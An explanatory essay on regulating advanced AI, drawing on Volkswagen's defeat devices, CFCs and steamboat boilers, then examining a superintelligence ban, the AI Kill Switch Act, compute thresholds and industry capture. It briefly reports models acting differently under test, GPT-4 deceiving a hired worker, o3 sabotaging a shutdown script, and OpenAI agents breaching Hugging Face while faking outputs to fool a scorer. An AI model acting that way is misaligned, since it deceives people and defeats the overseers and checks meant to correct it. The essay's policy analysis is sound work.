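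Researchers estimate the harm using air pollution models because individual deaths can't be traced to defeat devices. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated about 59 early deaths in the United States, with a range of 10 to 150. In a later study, Barrett and several of the same researchers estimated 1,200 early deaths across Europe from the cars sold in Germany. Volkswagen repaired or bought back most of the American cars, and the European Union added a road test for new models from 2017.

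Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem for AI, because a model's good behaviour in a test it recognises may be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The Volkswagen case suggests that systems should be measured in ordinary use, by someone the manufacturer does not control. For AI, that could mean giving outsiders access to records of how a model behaves in its real work, while protecting users' privacy.

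But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, so investigators could find documents, question witnesses and eventually read the code. A model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it. The cars also polluted almost every time people drove them, so a few trips exposed the problem. A model that misbehaved only when a rare opportunity arose could pass the equivalent of a road test for years.

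### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were useful in refrigerators and spray cans because they were stable and not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability let them drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom could then destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and emerge unchanged:

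Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The same atom could repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone from CFCs, and manufacturers disputed the theory. Measurement, substitutes and regulation then followed in stages:

1. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC spray cans, for which companies already had cheap alternatives.
2. In March 1985 governments signed a treaty that promised cooperation on ozone but set no limits.
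3. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Existing models had not predicted this.
4. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.
5. Measurements from research aircraft, released soon afterwards, gave strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole.
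6. Between 1988 and 1992, as manufacturers developed substitutes for refrigeration and other uses, governments turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

Governments restricted CFCs before scientists understood the Antarctic ozone hole, but thirteen years after researchers had explained how CFCs could destroy ozone. Without that explanation, governments would have had little reason to restrict a gas that seemed harmless. This case therefore supports doing research first more than the others do. It also supports early regulation, because the prospect of limits gave manufacturers a reason to develop substitutes for the remaining uses.

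Countries have since phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Estimates of how many skin cancers this will prevent depend on models of a world without the treaty. Some of the substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, which governments did not agree to limit until 2016.

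Monitoring has also caught violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Air sampling could not detect a secret AI project, because it releases no gas that spreads around the world.

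### Understanding a mechanism and measuring a failure

The four cases suggest that regulators can often manage without knowing why something fails if they can reliably tell whether it has failed or will. A boiler inspector did not need a theory of steam to see a seam leak at 165 pounds of pressure, and Kelsey's successors could reject a harmful drug without knowing which protein it affected.

But regulators need some understanding to choose the right measurement. If boilers had exploded only because of hydrogen or a sudden surge, a slow test with water would have shown little about their safety. The Franklin Institute burst boilers by raising the pressure gradually, which gave inspectors a reason to think the test was relevant. The companies that tested thalidomide did not look carefully for harm to embryos, so they missed its dangers. Molina and Rowland told other scientists which gases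 to watch and where to look for damage.

Regulators could therefore already set limits on AI failures they can count, such as broken rules or escapes from a sandbox. Interpretability would help them judge whether those counts predict behavior outside the test. A test for deception, for example, is useful only if models that pass it tend to be honest elsewhere, and researchers would have to show this before a regulator could rely on the score.

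### How AI differs

AI changes much faster than the older technologies did. Langlois and colleagues note that the western steamboat engine had reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s. A standard written in 1852 could therefore refer to a typical boiler and stay useful for years. The chemical structure of an approved drug does not change. But AI companies release new models every few months and can alter a model after its release, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new test.

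A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Drug trials have a related problem, since patients and doctors behave differently when they know who is receiving the real drug. Blinded trials partly solve this by keeping that information from both groups. This works because a dummy pill can look exactly like the real one, but testers cannot yet reliably make an artificial task look like real work to a capable model. Until they can, regulators would need to monitor real use as well as test before release.

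The most serious difference with AI is that society may not get to learn from repeated failures. Langlois and colleagues estimate that steamboat explosions on the western rivers killed about 1,560 people between 1839 and 1852, while Congress kept a weak law in place. Congress was still able to pass a better one. Governments were also able to respond to thalidomide, Volkswagen's cars and the ozone hole. If an AI system took control from people, or killed most of them, nobody could improve the rules afterward.

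This objection applies less to fraud, hacking and other harms that a society can survive. Regulators can count these harms and adjust their rules, as earlier governments did, provided they act faster than Congress did with steamboats. For a catastrophe that nobody has seen, they would have to measure warning signs instead, such as an AI's attempts to escape a sandbox or conceal evidence. Boiler inspectors also relied on a warning sign, but they could check it against hundreds of real explosions. AI regulators would have no such record of catastrophes, so they would need researchers to explain which smaller failures could lead to one.

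## Why is it hard to write workable rules for advanced AI?

Legislators who want to regulate advanced AI have no safety test that any inspector could carry out. Congress had one for steamboat boilers in 1852, when it rewrote its steamboat law and replaced the words "sound and fit for use" with a pressure test. Legislators also have to define what they are regulating, which is harder for AI than it was for boilers.

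### What each kind of rule requires a regulator to know

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford University policy brief, examined four rules that American politicians were then proposing: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It argued that such rules may fail to reduce the harm that legislators had in mind, or may conflict with something else that society values. Privacy rules, for example, have left some federal agencies without the demographic data they need to check whether their programmes treat groups equally.

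Licensing requires the most work from a regulator. The government needs an agency to issue licences, criteria for who may hold one, and standards for testing a model before release. Guha and colleagues expected setting these up to take months, if not years. They also warned that large companies could afford licences more easily than small competitors, so licensing might concentrate the market and hold back useful safety research.

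Auditing needs fewer officials because outside firms do the work, but the auditors still need a standard to check against. If the standard is loose and the company pays the auditor, the auditor may approve the company without proper scrutiny. Steamboat inspections had much the same problem when inspectors collected their fees from the boats' owners.

Even a registration rule requires officials to decide which systems developers must register, and when an update has changed a model so much that it counts as a new one. Disclosure rules raise the same questions, and their usefulness also depends on what the company chooses to measure. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, so a company could publish an accurate figure that gave readers a poor idea of what its model could do.

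Guha and colleagues thought governments should first find out more about the risks. They recommended that developers report harmful incidents, as drug companies do, and that a public body oversee private auditors. They also preferred to strengthen existing agencies rather than create a new one for all of AI. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States were taking government jobs, so a new agency would have struggled to find staff.

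Legislators have since followed some of this advice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar reports to an office within the state's financial regulator. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. Some governments have also hired more technical staff, for example at the UK's AI Security Institute.

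Licensing has made less progress in the United States. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to test and approve advanced models before deployment (Reason, 2025), but Congress has not passed it. In June 2026, President Trump instead created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

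### What a ban on superintelligence would already prohibit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one.

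The ban's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described its scope in different ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September, applied it to any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and to any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Their release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" and does not mention easy modification. Both versions also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

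Whether the September 3 wording would ban GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 depends on which humans are the standard. The leading models can write working software, translate between dozens of languages and answer questions from a law exam, and an ordinary adult cannot do all three. If the standard is an ordinary adult, the ban would probably cover every current frontier model and many older ones, including open models that people have already downloaded. If the standard is the best expert in each field, it would cover far fewer. The clause on easy modification broadens the ban, because a model that falls short alone may reach the standard with better tools or a little more training.

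The later wording is narrower, but there is no agreed list of domains. The same model might beat most people in 60 of 100 domains on a list that splits desk work into many domains, and in 40 of 100 on a list that gives more space to managing people or planning over several years. A company could then defend its model as legal by disputing the list. The clause on disempowering humanity is even harder to apply, because no regulator can safely test whether a model could do it. Officials would have to infer the danger from smaller abilities.

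The bill also lists such abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives other criteria and presents them as the definition of superintelligence itself, though they read more like precursors. Existing models have shown several of the abilities on the two lists.

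| Ability | Evidence from existing models |
|---|---|
| Deceiving humans | In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. |
| Entering secured systems without permission | OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face. |
| Speeding up AI research | Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods that reduced alignment failures. |
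| Continuing to run when a person tries to stop it | In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script in tests. |
| Modifying its own functions | Agents can rewrite their own notes and tools. Whether this counts depends on the meaning of "functions". |
| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Developers cannot confidently rule this out for their leading models, but laboratory evidence is limited. |

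If any one of these abilities is enough to ban a model, the bill would prohibit today's frontier models and probably GPT-4, which is more than three years old. That may be partly intentional. Casar said the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, such as AI developing new AI, but would not pause all AI systems. He was also enthusiastic about medical uses, but many models that help with medical research can also write convincing lies.

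It is also unclear what would happen to an existing model. The new department would supervise the removal of its dangerous capabilities, or its destruction if officials classified it as superintelligence. The ability to deceive would be difficult to remove, because a model that can write dialogue for a dishonest character can presumably also lie. Developers can train the model to lie less often, but it would still be able to lie.

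Vague wording matters more in this ban than in a reporting rule because people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that broke it. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The drafters could reduce this risk by naming a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum share of attempts in which a model escapes from a specified sandbox. They would then have to decide how to score a model that cheats or deliberately underperforms, and revise the test as models improve.

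The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump, who would have to sign the bill, says he wants to encourage superintelligence. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse on 3 January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one and could then adopt a clearer definition.

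### Testing the AI Kill Switch Act against the Hugging Face breach

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran took a narrower approach in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). The bill would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to stop their AI systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying such an order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

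The sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face when they introduced the bill on 23 July. But Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The drafters therefore could not have had the attack in mind, and the text fits it badly.

The bill has one test for the technology and two main tests for the company that operates it. The table applies them to the two OpenAI models named in accounts of the attack.

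| Test | Internal research model (about 95% of the agents) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Developers used computing worth over $100 million | Probably met | Probably met |
| The company offers the technology to third parties | Not met, because OpenAI never meant to release it | Met once OpenAI released it |
| The technology earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year | Not met | Not met, because Sol was not on sale in 2025 |

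On this reading, neither model makes OpenAI subject to the act. A new model cannot meet the revenue test in its first calendar year, which may be when regulators know least about it.

OpenAI might still be covered because it was selling older models in 2025, at least one of which probably earned $500 million. The bill would require a covered company to be able to shut down "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology mentions only the cost of computing. A court could therefore decide that OpenAI's older products made it a covered company and that its duties extended to the unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties.

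The definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle. An event counts as an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a structured test, ExploitGym, so the attack may not count as an incident.

A government lawyer could reply that the attack stopped being part of the test when the agents reached another company's servers. The bill partly supports this argument, since it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments, so OpenAI would have the stronger argument.

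Without the exemption, the attack would fit at least one of the bill's four types of incident:

- Sabotage of an instruction to shut down does not fit, because the published investigations describe no such instruction.
- Unintended conduct must kill at least 10 people or cause $100 million in economic damage. Nobody died, and running code on 41 servers probably did not cost that much.
- Concealment from a monitoring mechanism might fit. Some agents faked command outputs, but they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and a court would have to decide whether a scorer is a monitor.
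- A loss-of-control scenario fits best, since the agents pursued an unintended goal and got around restrictions without permission. But the bill repeats the testing exemption inside this definition.

Legislators have a good reason to exempt tests from incident reporting. Developers provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a law that treated every failed test as an incident would discourage them from running such tests. A better exemption would apply only while the effects stayed inside the test environment. Once an agent interacted with a system whose owner had not agreed to take part, the company would have to report the incident.

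Even with that change, the act would probably not have stopped the attack. OpenAI could already shut down its agents, but its staff let the tests continue after the June alert and did not discover the attack until 20 July. A report would have been due on 4 August. The company needed better monitoring and clearer instructions about when to stop, neither of which the bill explicitly requires. The Homeland Security Department could add such details to the rules, but it would have only 90 days after enactment to write them. The voluntary standards on how to shut down an AI system would not be due until 90 days after that.

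H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their leadership, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would regulate more of what companies do internally. Crowell & Moring report that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend even the "internal use" of a frontier model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover unreleased models, but officials would have to recognise the danger before the harm occurred.

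### Compute, cost and revenue as stand-ins for danger

Ideally, legislators would regulate models according to how dangerous they are. Nobody can measure danger directly, so legislators use proxies that are easier to measure and tend to correlate with it, such as training compute and company revenue. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an accountant can check revenue. Small companies can also use both figures to tell that a law does not apply to them.

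The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. California applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the cost of computing and revenue from the technology itself instead of a count of operations.

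These thresholds are more similar than they look. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its top speed, a dollar buys about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations and $100 million buys about 9 × 10²⁵, which is close to California's limit. But if the rental price fell to $1, training an equally capable model would cost $50 million, which is below the federal threshold. A threshold in dollars therefore weakens as computing gets cheaper, in addition to the decay that affects any fixed compute limit. H.R. 9917 partly addresses this by requiring the department to update its definitions every year.

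Capable models can also fall below the thresholds from the start. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under half the EU's limit and 4% of California's. At the rental price above, that computing would have cost less than $5 million. Guha and colleagues warned that developers could evade a compute limit by building several models just below it and combining their outputs. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability with far less computing.

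Revenue is a poor measure of the danger posed by a company that has no product to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised billions of dollars and said that its first product will be a safe superintelligence. Such a company could train a highly capable model without meeting the revenue test in either California's law or H.R. 9917. A company that only published its model for others to download might also fall outside H.R. 9917, which applies to firms that operate a system and offer it through a service. Extending the bill to cover that company would be hard, because it cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

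Other businesses might face duties that make little sense for them. An advertising network could meet every test in H.R. 9917 if it had spent $100 million on computing for the system that selects its adverts. The bill also covers companies that build products on another company's model. If such a company earned enough, it would have to be able to stop the model from running, which only the model's developer can do everywhere. The company could at least cut off its own product, and the department's rules could distinguish between cutting off a product and stopping the model itself.

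The cost test is also ambiguous because it counts the computing power used to "develop" a system, which could mean the final training run alone or the failed experiments before it as well. Under the broader meaning, a company that spent $30 million on the final run might still exceed the threshold because of its earlier experiments. A clear rule would list what to include, and companies would have to keep records that match the list.

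Proxies work best for deciding whom to examine first. The EU's law uses compute this way. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. These exceptions correct some of the threshold's errors, but only if officials have the evidence and staff to examine individual models. A flat threshold takes less work to administer but is easier to evade.

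### Who decides how to make a model safe?

After deciding which companies a law covers, legislators must decide what those companies have to do. They can prescribe a method, as the steamboat law did with its pressure test. They can require a result and leave the method to the company, or tell the company to write a safety plan and follow it. They can also hand part of the job to private regulators.

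| Kind of rule | Example | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed method | EU AI Act: developers must run adversarial tests on models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Required outcome | RAISE Act as legislators first passed it: no release if a model creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped from the final law | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations |
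| Company's own plan | California's SB 53: large developers must publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| Company's own plan | RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outside auditors | FRONTIER Act: independent audits of developers | Sponsors are still revising the bill | Not yet law |

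If a law describes a required method precisely, regulators can easily check whether a company followed it. But a detailed test can become useless within months as AI changes, and companies have little reason to do more than it requires. The EU's AI Act tries to avoid this by requiring tests that reflect "the state of the art", which leaves someone else to decide what that means. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

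Rules that specify an outcome let a company find the cheapest way to reach it, and they do not go out of date when testing methods change. The original RAISE Act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor could count these harms after a disaster, but beforehand the company and the state would have to agree on whether the risk was unreasonable. No test can yet measure how likely a frontier model is to kill 100 people. In negotiations, the legislature and Governor Kathy Hochul replaced this rule with duties much like California's.

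Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Legislators therefore do not have to choose between competing tests, and a company can adopt a better test without waiting for a new law. The law also protects whistleblowers, forbids false statements about the risks and makes the company liable if it does not follow its own framework.

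The weakness is that the company also decides how strict to be. It can change an inconvenient promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and a developer that had made the same promise under SB 53 could also legally drop it. The penalty is small for companies of this size, at most $1 million per violation, or 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run, although the damage to a company's reputation could cost more.

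The EU's code requires somewhat more. Signatories must define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, send their framework to the Commission and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Officials can question a framework that accepts too much risk. But they would need good reasons for wanting a stricter limit, and the evidence that companies use to rate their own models would often not provide them.

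Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments create regulatory markets. A government would set a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete to develop cheaper and better methods of oversight, and the government would take away the licence of any that missed the target. Private firms can also pay technical experts more than a public agency usually can.

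Such a market works only if the government can tell good regulators from lenient ones. It could do this from their safety records if accidents were frequent, but hardly if disasters were rare. Suppose one private regulator keeps the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 for each of its ten clients, while another allows 1 in 100. The careful regulator has a 99% chance of a year without a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 90% chance. Their records would usually look the same, and AI companies would have a reason to choose whichever was cheaper. Governments would have to judge private regulators by their methods instead, which again requires officials to know which methods work.

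No government has yet set up a full market of this kind for frontier AI. California's SB 813 proposed a version of it, and the FRONTIER Act would have private firms audit AI companies but not design the rules.

The FRONTIER Act also shows how a disagreement about who makes the rules can hold up a bill. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws if they protect people better than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her outline would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build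 their successors with little human involvement.

### Early enforcement and the case for imperfect rules

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and has begun by sending requests for information. It can fine companies that withhold the information or give misleading answers, and can go on to evaluate a model, restrict it or order its withdrawal. It is too early to tell whether the law makes models safer.

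The most prominent US case so far relies on older law. California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, which it could have done before it had any law on frontier AI. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of far more incidents than it reported publicly. If so, the difference may come partly from dishonesty and partly from different ideas of what counts as an incident. A legal definition of an incident would make it easier to tell these causes apart.

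Supporters of early regulation can use that example to argue that even a flawed law is useful. Reporting duties give officials a record of what goes wrong and practice in responding to it. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 2027. Another state department must review the law's definitions annually and recommend changes. Legislators could use the first results to decide whether 10²⁶ operations is the right threshold, instead of guessing. Guha and colleagues, who were sceptical of most proposals, supported incident reporting because it needs few resources and helps governments learn.

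The steamboat example only partly supports this argument. Congress did learn from its weak 1838 law, but it took 14 years to pass a better one. A flawed rule can also do harm if it persuades the public that somebody has dealt with the danger, or if companies spend their safety budgets on meeting an obsolete test.

These drawbacks are smaller for reporting rules than for bans or licences. A reporting rule with the wrong definition leads companies to file some useless reports and officials to miss some important incidents, while a ban with the wrong definition may stop harmless work and send people to prison, or leave the dangerous model legal. Legislators who are unsure of their definitions therefore have good reason to start with incident reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers, and to set a date for revising them. But if a danger is so great that they cannot wait to learn from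 the first failure, a broad and clumsy ban might be better than a precise rule that arrives too late.

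## Will AI companies capture the rules meant for them?

AI companies draft, fund and lobby for many of the rules that would govern them. Governments need some of this help, because few people outside the companies know enough to write a good test or choose a sensible threshold. But a company can use this influence to make a rule weaker than the public needs, or harder on its competitors than on itself.

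### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account in 1971. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler thought that industries in effect give politicians votes and campaign money in exchange for regulation. An established industry might want a subsidy, for example, or a licence requirement that keeps out new firms.

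Industries often succeed in shaping rules because the gains go to a few companies while the cost is spread across the public. Suppose a rule costs each of 130 million American households $5 a year and splits the $650 million equally among four companies. Each company gains more than $160 million, so it could spend $50 million on lobbyists and still profit. Households have little reason to oppose the rule, since just reading the bill would take more than $5 worth of a household's time.

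Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape any AI-specific law, and would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm. If compliance costs $5 million, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. This objection is weaker against laws that exempt small companies. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for large developers, so it does little to keep start-ups out.

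Stigler's theory explains why capture happens, but it makes capture too easy to allege, because almost every rule benefits some company. In 2014 Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who study regulation at Harvard, proposed a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. what the public interest required, in enough detail for others to dispute it
2. that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
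3. that the industry intended this change and helped to cause it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, the regulation still does some good, but less than it should. They add that industries can capture policy by getting rules loosened as well as by obtaining rules that shut out competitors.

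Safety campaigners say AI companies want weak rules or none. But a draft order from the Trump White House in late 2025 blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The draft called California's concern about catastrophic risk purely speculative, so the two sides also disagree about what serves the public interest.

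### Lobbying, jobs and information

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on how the AI industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its management of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Interviews like these can identify likely routes of influence but not how much any of them changed policy.

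Lobbyists try to persuade legislators and officials directly. In 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and that a later draft of the EU's AI Act left out the wording OpenAI disliked. Other companies wanted the same change, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's request mattered.

AI companies also lobby against each other. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic urged members of Congress in 2025 to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. More recently, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* cited unnamed sources who said disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate bill on hold. If the report is right, one company can delay a bill that senators from both parties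 support, though the company could want either a stronger bill or a weaker one.

Staff also move between government and industry. Albergotti reports that Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the US AI Safety Institute; Tarun Chhabra, another Biden administration official; and policy staff who had worked for Republicans. An official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer. But an official could also impress employers by being a demanding regulator, and companies and governments both need people who understand the other. Such hires are therefore weak evidence of capture unless someone can link them to particular decisions.

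Influence through information is easier to study, because federal agencies publish most of the comments they receive on proposed rules. Some scholars fear that companies gain control over these rules by submitting more technical material than officials can handle. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in responses to 40 federal requests for comment related to AI. They collected 13,698 comments, removed short attachments, duplicates and mass campaigns, and analysed the remaining 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

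Businesses cited fewer sources in their public comments than other organisations. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators.

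This finding doesn't rule out capture by other means. Citation counts don't measure influence, and Tran and colleagues mention earlier research in which business comments had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Their business category also covers every kind of firm, not only AI developers. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the detailed arguments to them. Companies can also present their best evidence in private meetings, which leave no public comment to count.

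### Election money in 2026

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI in the 2026 midterm elections, and people in the AI industry funded both. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* traces their donors through election filings, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their spending and results.

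| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Main named donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million one of its groups had raised |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

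The success rates are weak evidence of which side bought more influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, while Public First backed fewer and had several hard contests. Two of the races were too close to call when NDTV Profit published these figures.

The most closely watched fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, although Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. The result may have frightened other legislators, but it also mobilised Leading the Future's opponents. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Meta later withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was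 Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Winning candidates did not always adopt their donors' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida but backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails.

Donors who want to prevent regulation don't need a majority, however. A bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible veto, so a company that can persuade a few senators may be able to block it even if most of the candidates the company backed ignore its wishes. Opponents of regulation therefore get more influence for their money than supporters do.

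### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been sharing privately with congressional offices. The draft turned the company's June policy framework into legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded company with no product to sell, which a revenue test alone would miss.

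The draft would require these developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. If an evaluator found an imminent danger of a listed kind, it would have 72 hours to report it. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

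Critics objected most to the limits on the government's power to stop a model. It could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could halt the model. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

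The word "imminent" could matter as much as the figures. Suppose testers thought a model had a 1% chance of helping someone cause an epidemic that killed 10,000 people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths, twice the draft's figure, but a judge could reasonably refuse to call a 1% chance imminent.

Anthropic's own earlier position is a useful benchmark for the public-interest part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the June framework as a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Anthropic also said then that Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong as the framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.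 The draft was a retreat from those positions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

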